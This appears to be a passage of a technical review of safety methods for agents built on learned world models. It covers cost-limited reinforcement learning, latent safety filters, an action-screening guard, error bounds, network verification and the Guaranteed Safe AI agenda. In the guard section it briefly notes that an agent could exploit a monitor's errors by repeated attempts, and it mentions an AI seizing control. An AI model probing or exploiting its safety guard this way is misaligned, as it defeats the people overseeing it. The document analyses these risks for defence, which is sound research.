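| Task | DreamerV3, reward | SafeDreamer, reward | DreamerV3, cost | SafeDreamer, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car racing | 775.1 | 763.1 | 580.1 | 0.04 |
| Driving a track with barriers | 32.2 | 25.3 | 56.4 | 0.43 |

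DreamerV3 trained for reward alone, so a large gap is unsurprising. LAMBDA, an earlier agent that also used a world model to limit cost, is a more informative comparison. On five tasks with camera input, SafeDreamer earned similar rewards with 94.3 percent less cost. Its cost depended heavily on the size of the latent state and on the reconstruction loss, which suggests that the world model must keep details that matter for safety.

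In a driving simulator, SafeDreamer reached its destination in all ten test drives, but it spent an average of 2.2 steps per drive in a collision or off the road. Like DreamerV3, SafeDreamer's agents learned what to avoid by running into things.

### Penalising what the model does not know

An agent that learns only from recordings cannot correct its model by trial and error, so it needs some protection against forecasts that go beyond its data. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the predicted reward $\hat r$:

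$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here $u(s,a)$ estimates how wrong the model's prediction could be for action $a$ in state $s$. Suppose $u$ is never smaller than the true error, and $\lambda = \gamma r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $r_{\max}$ is the largest one-step reward. Yu and colleagues prove that a policy's expected return in reality is then at least as high as its return in the penalised model, so an agent cannot score well under the penalty by exploiting the model's mistakes.

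The penalty is severe in theory. With a discount of 0.99 and a maximum reward of 1, $\lambda$ is 99, so an error of one percentage point in the probability of an outcome would bring a penalty of at least 0.99, about the most reward a single step can give. Nobody has an exact upper bound on the error either. In practice, Yu and colleagues train several networks, each predicting an average outcome and a spread around it. They use the largest spread as $u$ and choose $\lambda$ by hand. They intend this to capture both kinds of uncertainty, but a network learns its spread from the variation in its data. If all the networks predict a narrow spread around a wrong average for an unfamiliar action, the penalty is small.

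The penalty improved the average score on 11 of 12 sets of recordings of simulated running and hopping robots. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is an expert's, the score rose from 9.7 to 63.3 on one set and fell from 56.0 to 23.7 on the remaining set. These scores measure how well the robots moved, not how much damage they did. The penalty also allows an agent to take a few risky actions if the reward is high enough. This may help a robot learn to run, but it is a poor rule for a robot near people.

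*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts the method from *MOPO* to real robots and bases the penalty on epistemic uncertainty.

### Finding the point of no return

A robot that has yanked an open bag of sweets upwards may be unable to stop a spill even before any sweets fall out, so a classifier that recognises spilled sweets warns too late. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) therefore computes the latent states from which the robot can no longer avoid failure. Reachability analysis comes from control theory and normally needs equations for the machine's motion and a hand-written description of failure. The paper replaces the equations with a world model and the description with a classifier trained on labelled images.

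Let $\ell(z)$ be the classifier's output, which is negative for failures. For a world model without randomness, the safety value of a state is

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V\big(f(z,a)\big)\Big\}$$

where $f$ is the predictor. The minimum makes the value record the worst moment on the way, and the maximum assumes that the robot does its best from here on. If $V(z)$ is negative, the robot will fail whatever it does.

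Suppose $\ell$ is 1 while the robot holds the bag still, 0.6 just after a yank and −1 once sweets are on the table. Every action after the yank leads to a spill, so that state has a value of $\min(0.6, -1) = -1$. If lifting slowly leads to a state with a value of 0.8, the state before the yank has a value of $\min(1, \max(-1, 0.8)) = 0.8$, and the robot can still stay safe by lifting slowly.

A filter uses this value to check actions from any source, including a person with a remote control. It predicts the latent state the proposed action would produce. If the value of that state is above a small margin, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, a safety policy that has learned to keep the value as high as possible takes over. Both the value and the safety policy are learned from imagined rollouts, so training requires no real spills beyond those in the original recordings.

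In one simulated task, a robot had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. The filter reduced failures from 36 to 20 percent of 50 trials and raised safe successes from 64 to 80 percent. In one recorded failure, the safety value turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, but the classifier didn't react until step 28, when they had fallen. A different filter, which estimated the probability of failure, was hard to tune. With a threshold of 10 percent, it allowed failures in 28 percent of trials. Lowering the threshold to 5 percent reduced failures to 22 percent but left 70 percent of the tasks unfinished.

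Nakamura and colleagues then used a real robot arm and an open bag of Skittles. They trained the world model on 1,300 recordings, including 150 demonstrations of spills. To get a policy that reliably caused spills, they trained it on demonstrations of lifting the bag from its closed end while the opening was secretly sealed. This policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills were of a single sweet. The filter did not interfere with a good policy, which spilled one sweet in 15 runs with or without it. With so few runs, the true failure rate of the filtered bad policy could be from about 8 to 55 percent.

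The filter still worked when the researchers changed the colour of the Skittles bag or the tablecloth, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which were stiffer. It began to intervene with one of them, but not successfully. The encoder probably recognised the new bags as bags, but the predictor had never learned how they moved.

### Treating the unfamiliar as a failure

An unfamiliar situation can also make a latent safety filter confidently wrong. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows this with a simulated car whose world model was trained without recordings of cars inside a forbidden zone. The model predicted that if the car drove into the zone, it would jump to a safe place outside. The filter therefore calculated that driving in was safe.

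The filter counts a state as a failure if the model is too uncertain about the transition that led to it. To estimate this uncertainty, several networks predict the next latent state, and the filter measures how much their predictions disagree beyond the randomness that each network predicts. The check has to cover the state and the action together, because the imagined state after the jump looked normal and a check on that state alone would have missed the error.

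The table gives results for a simulated robot that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The figures are percentages of 1,000 trials.

| Filter | Failed | Succeeded safely | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 58 | 1 |
| Plain latent filter | 30 | 68 | 1 |
| With largest predicted spread, as in *MOPO* | 25 | 64 | 11 |
| With variation between the networks' averages | 18 | 54 | 28 |
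| With disagreement beyond expected randomness | 20 | 72 | 8 |

Counting unfamiliar states as failures prevented a third of the failures that the plain filter had allowed. The version with the fewest failures counted ordinary randomness as a gap in the model's knowledge and left more than a quarter of the tasks unfinished. The best compromise between preventing failures and finishing tasks still failed in one trial out of five, and it overrode 38 percent of the robot's actions, compared with 7 percent for the plain filter. On a real robot, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded sequences that had toppled a Jenga tower, and the new filter prevented more collapses than the plain one.

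The filter sets its uncertainty threshold from familiar recordings, so it rarely raises an alarm in familiar situations. The threshold can't similarly ensure that the filter catches unfamiliar situations, because nobody has a representative sample of them. The networks can also make the same wrong forecast.

Other researchers have made latent filters easier to use. In *AnySafe* (2025), a user can specify what to avoid with an image, without retraining the filter. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) replaces the sudden switch to the safety policy with smooth corrections. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) describes a filter that steered a real humanoid robot around a bin while an external graphics processor ran the calculations.

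All these filters depend on what the latent state contains. If the encoder gives a safe situation and a dangerous one the same latent state, the filter must treat them alike. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures how many safe actions a filter must refuse because of this. It sorts recorded combinations of state and action into cells of similar ones and counts how many safe combinations share a cell with a dangerous one. If 200 of 1,000 safe combinations do, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least 20 percent of safe actions to catch every recorded danger.

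Mootz and colleagues compared three ways to use safety labels in a visual navigation task: training a classifier on the finished world model, adding the labels to the world model's own training, and training a separate encoder for safety alone. They calibrated the three resulting filters to the same limit on accepted dangerous actions, and the separate encoder refused the fewest safe actions and let the planner reach the most goals. A separate encoder can keep details that the world model's encoder has dropped, but not details that the camera never captured. To let through at most 1 percent of dangerous actions, calibration requires at least 99 recorded examples of such actions, held out from training.

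### How a slow level loses a hazard

The same problem becomes worse in a hierarchy, because an upper level that drops fast detail can routinely miss brief hazards. Suppose the upper level of a warehouse robot's world model predicts one state every four seconds, and a forklift crosses the robot's aisle in one second, at an unpredictable time. The upper level gives the robot a subgoal on the far side of the crossing. Its forecast that the robot will be there in four seconds may be accurate to the centimetre in nearly every recording, because nearly all recordings are free of collisions. But omitting the forklift is a decision-critical error whenever the forklift is in the way.

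The lower level may not correct this, even if its own latent state includes the forklift. In H-JEPA, the planner of Zhang and colleagues, the lower level searches for actions that end as close as possible to the subgoal. A route past the front of the forklift and a route that brushes it get the same score if both end equally close to the subgoal. H-JEPA also measures that closeness in the upper level's latent space, so a forklift that this space does not represent does not affect the score. Zhang and colleagues tested whether robots reached their goals, but not whether they hit anything on the way.

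#### Predicting hazards at every level

One remedy is to give each level its own hazard predictor. The upper predictor's label has to cover the whole step and not only the state at the end. If $c_t$ is 1 when harm occurs at basic step $t$, the label for an upper step that covers the basic steps in $B_k$ is

$$c^{\mathrm{up}}_k = \max_{t \in B_k} c_t$$

Training on this label would teach the upper encoder to keep information that helps predict harm, but the forklift would remain unpredictable. If a forklift is in the way at one crossing in twenty, the upper level can at best predict a 5 percent risk, which is enough to favor another aisle but not to choose exactly when to cross.

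*Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026) tested hazard prediction at two levels. The upper policy sets a subgoal every $k$ steps, and a cost model estimates the probability that the subgoal is a safe place. The researchers found that this was not enough, because the upper policy learned to choose safe places behind obstacles, which the lower policy then had to get around. They therefore added a critic that estimates the total cost of pursuing a subgoal, including the cost of reaching it.

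A robot can also act unsafely on the way to a well-chosen subgoal, for instance by moving too fast. To reduce this risk, the program uses a world model to simulate a random number of steps towards the subgoal and trains the lower policy to make the resulting state safer. Checking safety at every simulated step instead made training unstable and produced less safe behaviour, partly because errors built up over long rollouts.

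In simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, the method had a higher success rate than earlier safe-learning methods and stayed within its safety limit in every training run. These results are good evidence for predicting harm at both levels, but they do not test the forklift problem, because the upper policy worked with known coordinates and only the lower level used a world model. There was no learned upper latent state that could omit a hazard. The checks on imagined futures also shape the policy during training and do not block actions while the robot is running.

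*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) checks safety only at the upper level. The method learns the probability that a skill, such as "go through the door", will run safely from start to finish, and uses this probability to decide which skills to allow. It doesn't need a complete model of the environment, but it doesn't change how the robot carries out a skill once the skill has started.

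#### A fast check that can refuse

A latent safety filter could run below the hierarchy and check each basic action before the robot carries it out. It would receive a new image several times a second (15 times in the Skittles experiment), so it could still detect a forklift that appears between two upper-level steps. If the filter had a separate safety encoder, it would not depend on the information kept in the planner's latent states.

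Of the three remedies, this has the best evidence from real machines, but that evidence comes from filters that checked actions chosen by people or single-level policies. If a filter under a hierarchical planner stops the robot for the forklift without telling the upper level why, the upper level may send the robot straight back towards the crossing, or choose a subgoal that requires more speed to make up for lost time. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) warns that mismatched representations or timing between levels can produce unsafe behaviour that neither level would produce alone. The planner should therefore use the filter's refusals when making its next plan.

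#### Passing uncertainty upwards

The lower level could also output how uncertain it is about reaching each subgoal safely, so that the upper level can choose a different subgoal if the uncertainty is too high. The lower level would have to estimate the risk of the whole sequence of basic steps, because the risks of the single steps don't determine the total. If each of 20 basic steps has an independent 0.5 percent risk of harm, the risk for the whole upper step is $1 - 0.995^{20}$, or about 9.5 percent, while averaging over the steps would give only 0.5 percent. But if the risk comes from one unfamiliar object that is either dangerous throughout or harmless throughout, the total may be close to 0.5 percent.

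Passing uncertainty from lower levels to upper ones is the least tested remedy. The filter of Seo and colleagues uses epistemic uncertainty, but only at a single level. HWM and H-JEPA replan from new observations, but their lower levels do not pass up an estimate of how uncertain a subgoal is. Even if they did, the upper level would need a safer alternative to choose, and the estimate would not reflect a hazard that the lower level's representation had also lost.

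### Testing robots and cars inside a world model

A world model can also help prevent harm by letting developers test a machine in simulation before it is used. In December 2025, Google DeepMind described a simulator, based on its video generator Veo, for testing robot policies. The simulator receives a policy's actions and generates what the robot's cameras would show next. Researchers can add an unfamiliar object to the opening images or change the background, and look for unsafe behaviour without risk to anyone.

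The team compared the simulator's predictions with the results of more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a policy on five tasks for a two-armed robot. The simulator predicted which versions would do better and which kinds of change to a scene would cause the most trouble. These predictions help a developer choose between policies, but they do not show how often the chosen policy will hurt someone. In separate tests by Shang and colleagues, a world model ranked policies well but overestimated how often they succeeded.

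Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, announced a world model for driving in February 2026. The model builds on Genie 3 and generates both camera images and the readings of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Engineers can change the car's route, the traffic or the weather, and can simulate events that Waymo's cars almost never meet, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. The announcement included examples but no figures for how closely simulated outcomes match real ones. Such figures are hard to get for the rarest events because there are hardly any real cases to compare with.

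A failure in a simulator like this is more useful than a pass. If the simulated car hits the elephant, engineers can study the scene and repeat the important part on a closed track with a dummy. If the car stops in time, they have to ask whether a real elephant would have moved as the simulated one did. Wang and colleagues add that the test's value depends on how independent the simulator is from the system it evaluates. If both were trained on the same recordings, they may share the same gaps, and a policy that does not account for swerving cyclists may pass because the simulated cyclists never swerve.

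### A predictor without goals

SafeDreamer's cost predictor can detect only the kinds of harm in its training data. In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a more general predictor called Scientist AI, which would have no goals and take no actions. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to estimate how likely different answers to a question are. One use would be to screen an AI agent's proposed actions, estimating the chance that each would cause harm and blocking it if that chance was too high.

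The estimate would not rely on the single best theory. If $D$ is the data and $T$ a theory, the probability of harm from action $a$ is

$$P(\text{harm} \mid a, D) = \sum_T P(T \mid D)\,P(\text{harm} \mid a, T)$$

Suppose a robot is about to drop a crate onto a conveyor belt. The most likely theory, with a probability of 90 percent, is that the crate is empty, which would make the risk of harm 0.1 percent. The alternative is that it contains a gas cylinder, which would make the risk 30 percent. The average over both theories, weighted by their probabilities, is about 3.1 percent. With a limit of 1 percent, the guard would block the drop, but it would allow it if it used only the most likely theory. This protection fails if none of the theories includes a gas cylinder, or if the system gives that theory far too little weight.

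The 2025 paper set out a research plan and did not present a working system. Two objections apply even if the predictor is very accurate.

Predictions can change what they predict. Suppose a predictor publishes the chance that a bank will fail. If it publishes 2 percent, customers stay calm and the chance really is 2 percent. If it publishes 90 percent, customers rush to withdraw their money and the chance really is 90 percent. Both forecasts are accurate, so training for accuracy does not determine which one the predictor will give, even though the second makes the bank likely to fail. One solution is to predict what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. This removes the feedback loop, but the prediction may be wrong when people do see it. Similarly, when a guard blocks an action, nobody finds out what the action would have done, so false alarms are hard to correct.

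A predictor without goals can also become part of an agent. A short program could use it to estimate which of a thousand actions is most likely to make a company rich, carry out that action, and repeat. This is model predictive control, with the predictor as the world model and the program supplying the goal. Training a predictor without goals therefore does not prevent harm unless someone also controls who may query it and how they use its predictions.

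An agent that must submit every plan to the guard can still exploit the guard's errors if it has unlimited attempts, just as planners exploit errors in a world model. Limiting the number of attempts would help, as would alerting people when the guard refuses many plans in a row.

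## What can be proved about a learned world model

Cost limits, safety filters and guards all rely on a learned model's forecasts, but tests cover only some of the forecasts the model could make. A proof can cover every case of a given kind, but it may prove something much weaker than a robot's safety.

Engineers might prove that the network predicting a warehouse robot's position never outputs a jump of more than 10 centimetres per step, for any input within a stated range. This is a property of the network, and it would hold even if every forecast were wrong. A stronger result would be that a plan is safe inside the model, meaning that no rollout of the plan, or at most a known share of them, contains a collision. The plan could still endanger people near the real robot if the model's forecasts are wrong.

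To show that a robot's plan is safe inside the model, engineers have to follow the network's behaviour through every step of the rollout and define a collision in terms of the latent state. To show that the plan is safe in the world, they also need a limit on the model's error in the states the robot will reach, and evidence that the latent state contains the information that determines whether a collision occurs. *Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models* (2026) describes a planner that has no separate collision check and relies on the learned model not to predict motion into obstacles. The paper acknowledges that reaching the goal in the model does not guarantee success in reality.

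### How one-step errors add up

Let $d$ be the total variation distance between the model's distribution for the next state and the true one. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. If $d$ is 0.001, the model might assign zero probability to a slip when the true probability is 0.1 percent, but its error for any event in a single step cannot exceed 0.1 percentage points.

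Now imagine the model and the world running side by side, from the same state and with the same rule for choosing actions. As long as they have matched so far, one can pair up their random outcomes so that they match at the next step with a probability of at least $1-d$. They then match for all $H$ steps with a probability of at least $(1-d)^H$, and only the remaining cases can make their chances of failure differ. If $P$ is the true chance of failure within $H$ steps and $\hat P$ is the model's estimate,

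$$|P - \hat P| \le 1-(1-d)^H \le Hd$$

With $d = 0.001$ and $H = 200$, the gap is at most 20 percentage points by the simpler formula and 18.1 by the tighter one. A real system could reach the tighter limit if every step carried a 0.1 percent chance of a fatal slip that the model leaves out. The model would then predict no failures, while the true risk over 200 steps would be 18.1 percent. Certifying a risk below 1 percent when the model predicts zero requires $d$ to be at most 0.00005.

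Accuracy of this kind is very hard to demonstrate. To rule out a single unpredicted outcome with a probability above 0.00005, engineers would need to try the same action in the same state about 60,000 times without seeing that outcome. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version of the bound and give a number of trials sufficient to meet its condition. For an environment with only 100 states and five actions, their formula gives about 40 trillion trials of each action in each state. Fewer trials might be enough, but Goodall and Belardinelli themselves call the assumption of a small error in every state "quite strong".

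They suggest that the error may need to be small only in states that matter for safety. A theorem in *A Doeblin-Anchored Contrastive Chart for Learning Markov Transition Kernels* (2026) similarly weights the error in each state by how often the system visits it, provided that the data cover the visited states. Errors in states that a robot never enters then have no weight. But a planner helps determine which states the robot enters, and its search may favour states where the model is too optimistic.

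*Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024) connects the bound to the KL divergence, which Dreamer's training losses include. The total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, so a divergence of 5 billionths of a nat would guarantee that $d$ is at most 0.00005. DreamerV3 stops reducing its KL losses once they fall below 1 nat, so a low training loss is not evidence that the model is this accurate.

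The bound is useless for models that predict a single next state, such as LeWM, because the total variation distance is 1, its maximum, even if the prediction is off by only a millimetre. A guarantee for these models requires a limit on the size of the error instead, and a safety margin wider than the error that can build up.

### When the latent state omits the danger

All of this assumes that the states being compared include everything relevant to harm. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) constructs a system in which the latent model makes no errors and the safety filter still fails.

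In a version of their example, a robot's latent state contains its position but not the temperature of its motor. The motor's excess heat starts at 0.01, doubles every second and destroys the motor at 1. The robot stands still, the model predicts its position perfectly, and the motor fails within seven seconds. An identical robot that starts with no excess heat remains safe. Both robots produce the same latent states and actions throughout, so a monitor that receives only those can't tell them apart.

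A guarantee is possible if the missing quantity fades by itself or can reduce safety only by a limited amount. Let $h$ be the true safety of a state, negative if the state is unsafe. Under their conditions, Mootz and colleagues prove that

$$h \ge -\left(\frac{L\gamma}{\alpha} + D\right)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the largest error in the predicted motion of the latent state, $L$ is how steeply the filter's safety score can change, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the filter lets the score fall towards its limit. $D$ is the furthest true safety can fall below a reference value among reachable states that share one latent state.

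Suppose safety is measured as the clearance around a robot in metres, $L$ is 1, $\gamma$ is 0.02 and $\alpha$ is 0.5. Model error can then reduce the clearance by 0.04 metres. If the robot's load can also sway by 0.10 metres without changing the latent state, the robot may come 0.14 metres closer than the limit allows. The designer has to add 0.14 metres to the limit and check that the filter can still enforce it.

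Mootz and colleagues estimated the bound for learned encoders of a cart balancing a pole. They could tell which encoders gave a useful guarantee from $D$, but not from the model error. An engineer who picked the encoder with the lowest prediction error could therefore pick one that hides the danger. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) describes a related problem, in which a model can recognise a failure once it happens but not predict it.

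### Checking the network itself

Network verification calculates limits on a network's output over a range of inputs. Suppose one unit computes $2a - b$, where $a$ and $b$ each lie between 0 and 1. Its output must lie between −1 and 2. A program can carry such intervals through every layer. The final limits are certain to hold, but they are often loose because simple intervals ignore how quantities depend on each other. For example, the same method gives limits of −1 and 1 for $a - a$, which is always 0. In a rollout, each pass through the network starts from the interval produced by the previous pass. If the interval doubles in width at each step, it is about a thousand times wider after ten steps.

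In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of experimental collision-avoidance networks for aircraft, which had 300 hidden units each. Later tools can handle much larger networks, but they are usually used to prove that small changes to an image do not change the label the network gives it. Proving that a rollout is safe would take much more than this.

Another option is a neural certificate, a second network that makes a property easier to check. For a swinging load, the certificate might compute a number that starts below 1, never rises from one step to the next, and exceeds 1 wherever the load would hit a wall. Verifying these three facts proves that the load will not hit the wall, without simulating every path. But the second fact depends on how the load moves. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) notes that existing methods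 need an accurate model of the safety-relevant dynamics, need dynamics that are fully known and differentiable, or do not scale to large environments.

### Finite abstractions and shields

A verifier can also work on a simplified copy of the model. It sorts latent states into a finite number of cells, such as "in a clear aisle" and "in a collision", and estimates the probability of moving between cells. A model checker, a program that calculates probabilities in finite models, can then calculate the probability of a collision. If that probability is at most 0.0001 per step, it is at most 2 percent over 200 steps. If the simplified copy may also be wrong by 0.00005 per step, the limit rises to 3 percent.

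In 2022 and 2023, Delgrange and colleagues learned abstractions of this kind and measured their error on small control tasks, such as balancing a pole. Delgrange writes that current error estimates are conservative and often assume fixed data or a fully explored environment. Neither assumption holds for a robot that keeps learning.

A shield checks an agent's actions against a rule, such as "never collide, and stop at a red light". Classical shields can guarantee that the agent obeys the rule, but they need a reliable model of the relevant dynamics in advance. Goodall and Belardinelli use DreamerV3's learned model instead. Their shield samples rollouts of the agent's policy and switches to a backup policy if too many of them break the rule. A value function estimates the danger beyond the end of the rollouts. On a small set of Atari games, agents with this shield broke the rules considerably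 less often during training than agents trained with other safety-aware methods. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that their shield lacks the strict guarantee of a classical one.

Sampling adds an error of its own. To estimate the risk within $\epsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$, their theorem calls for at least

$$m = \frac{2}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

rollouts. For a precision of 1 percentage point at 95 percent confidence, this is about 74,000 rollouts from each state the shield checks. *RECREG* (2026), which describes a shield with a similar bound, also considers exact model checking. This removes the sampling error but leaves the error of the learned model.

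### Error limits from recorded data

Conformal prediction bounds a model's next error using its errors on recorded transitions that engineers kept out of training. If a new transition comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any place when all the errors are ranked by size. With 399 recorded errors, the chance that the new one exceeds them all is therefore at most 1 in 400. Over 20 steps, the chance that any error exceeds the largest recorded one is at most 5 percent. Reducing this to 1 percent over 200 steps takes at least 19,999 recorded transitions.

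*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a JEPA based on LeWM. Its planner, SLS², surrounds the planned path through latent space with a tube wide enough to contain the deviations that errors within the limit could cause. It accepts a plan only if the whole tube avoids states that a classifier marks as unsafe. The table gives the percentage of simulated trials in which the robot obeyed the rule, with about 35 trials per task. The third column shows the better of two versions that applied the rule without a tube. The latent safety filter follows the method of Nakamura and colleagues.

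| Task and rule | No rule applied | Rule without a tube | Latent safety filter | SLS² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-joint arm, limited joint angle | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Moving a cube, gripper below 9 cm | 0 | 30.6 | 0 | 94.3 |
| Moving a rope around an obstacle | 54.3 | 77.8 | 37.1 | 100 |

Allowing for model error clearly helped on the cube and rope tasks. But the results are compatible with a true violation rate of up to 8 percent where 35 trials produced no violations, and up to 19 percent on the cube task, where there were two. Nath and colleagues also moved a rope with two real robot arms, but that test used their basic planner, without safety rules or tubes.

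Their theorem assumes that the errors during planning come from the same source as the recorded ones. A planner that searches for unusual actions can violate this assumption. To reduce this risk, Nath and colleagues varied the starting points and goals in the recordings and kept the tube within a region of familiar latent states. The theorem covers only whether the latent state stays inside the tube, not the additional risk that the classifier mistakes an unsafe state for a safe one.

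Engineers can also test the whole system without drawing conclusions from the model. If 3,000 independent trials produce no failures, they can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 percent, but only under the conditions tested.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that tests alone are not enough for the most dangerous AI systems. In one of its examples, a car drives a million miles without human intervention, which suggests a failure rate below one per million miles. But a car that fails once per million miles on average would still have a 37 percent chance of driving that far without a failure. Other drivers may also become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them, and the test result would then no longer apply.

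Their alternative has three parts. A world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier supplies a proof that the system meets the specification, or an upper bound on the probability that it violates it. This result holds within the world model, so it shows that the system is safe in the real world only if the model is good enough.

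Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would provide. A learned simulator that nobody can inspect, such as Dreamer 4, would be at level 1 of 5. Level 3 requires human experts to audit the whole model, and level 4 requires a proof that it correctly simplifies the laws of physics. Level 5 has no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world. One suggestion for reaching the middle levels is to have language models write the world model as a program that experts can read.

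Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a model can include its own uncertainty, in reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a plan that is safe in the model for $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $n = 200$, this lower bound is only 81.9 percent. Someone also has to justify the value of $\epsilon$, even for failures that are missing from the training data.

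They also argue that an AI system could seize control only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. But a plan can succeed with accurate predictions about a few things, while showing that it is safe requires predicting every harmful side effect. An agent can also correct its mistakes as it goes, and the theorem of Richens and colleagues allows a highly capable agent to have no useful estimate of the probability of rare accidents.

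Finally, they reply that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes those assumptions explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down so that other people can challenge them, but it isn't evidence that they are true.

The objection is weakest for narrow rules. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a model could allow for everything a person might do instead of predicting what they will do. Suppose people walk at up to 2 metres per second, and a robot moving at 1 metre per second needs half a second to stop. If the robot brakes whenever someone comes within 1.5 metres, it will stop before they touch, whichever way the person walks. The guarantee assumes that the robot detects everyone and that nobody runs. The rule also makes the robot nearly useless in a crowd.

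### From physical systems to software

Dalrymple founded the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British research funding agency, to develop these ideas. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. The original plan was to demonstrate AI with mathematical safety guarantees in critical industries, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

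The programme has since changed direction. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), Dalrymple said that a dedicated team for developing specialised AI had become much less valuable because general models would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities. ARIA cancelled that part of the programme and moved £18 million into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. It also dropped a planned call for projects on physical systems in favour of cybersecurity, where eight projects now share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

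Software is a more promising starting point, because its code largely defines what it does. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which verified software components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Success with software would still be little evidence that anyone can prove that a camera-based model correctly predicts where a forklift will be. Ammann hopes to extend the tools to energy, transport and medical devices, and notes that as AI takes over proving, people will have to concentrate on auditing the specifications and assumptions.

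Delgrange proposes building verification into how the world model is learned. The agent would turn a formal rule into a reward, learn a model that a verifier can analyse, and keep measuring how much the model differs from reality. In the paper's example, a delivery robot trained in a warehouse's main corridor finds a shortcut that it has rarely visited. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe because it has no data on the forklifts there. The verifier should therefore mark the route as uncertified until the robot has collected more data.

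If the environment changes, a language model would write a new world model as a short program. The verifier would then check the program against the rule and return any counterexamples. It could detect that the program permits a collision, but it could not confirm that the program describes the warehouse correctly. Delgrange proposes this process as an agenda, reports no experiments, and acknowledges that errors in the abstraction or the specification could grow as the process repeats.

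### Whether only symbolic models can be certified

In *AI and World Models*, Worden (2026) argues that neural networks cannot serve as certified world models. He imagines a program that multiplies by looking up answers in an enormous table of unknown origin. Even if it passes 120 tests, there is no reason to trust its next answer, because no theory connects the tested entries with the rest. For an ordinary calculator, an engineer can prove that the method works for every pair of numbers and use tests to confirm the theory. In Worden's view, a large network resembles the table, since its only complete description is a list of billions of weights. He concludes that a certifiable world model must consist of symbolic AI or conventional software.

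The argument is stronger against tests than against proofs. Verification tools prove statements about every input in a range without needing a simple theory of the network. Such proofs are difficult for large networks because they require a lot of computation and because the property is hard to state, since nobody can write down exactly which arrays of pixels show a child.

Symbolic models have an advantage because people can read their rules and a model checker can work through them exactly. But the rules can be wrong. If the model contains the rule that forklifts never use aisle 4, and one does, a proof that relies on that rule doesn't guarantee what will happen. A robot with a camera also usually needs a neural network to determine which symbols apply to the scene.

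Worden adds that a world model has to cover people's social and mental lives as well as physics, because AI systems can do harm there too. He concedes that theories of human behaviour predict poorly. A model could represent this uncertainty with broad probability distributions, which would lead a guard to block more actions.

### Models with several levels

Goodall and Belardinelli, Nath and colleagues, and Mootz and colleagues all work with a single latent space that has no slower level above it, so none of these results covers a world model with several learned levels.

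A slower level can make the finite-horizon bound easier to meet, but only if engineers measure its error directly. With a stride of 20, a plan of 200 basic steps takes 10 upper steps, so an error of 0.001 per upper step would be small enough to certify a risk of 1 percent. If engineers instead calculate the upper level's error by adding up the errors of the 20 basic steps, they gain nothing, because each basic step must still have an error of about 0.00005 to keep the total at 0.001. Direct measurement works only if the upper state covers harm during the whole step, and the result holds only for the lower-level controller used in the measurement.

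Extra levels can also lose more information about a situation. In H-JEPA, an upper encoder can't separate situations that the lower level has merged, and it may merge more by giving different lower states the same upper state. True safety therefore varies at least as much among situations that share an upper state as among those that share a lower state, so a guarantee like that of Mootz and colleagues may need a wider margin.

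The closest existing result is about controllers. In 2025, Delgrange and colleagues combined learned policies for separate rooms into a plan for a whole building, with a guarantee for the combination. The upper level was a map that they supplied rather than learned, so learning could not cause it to omit a hazard.

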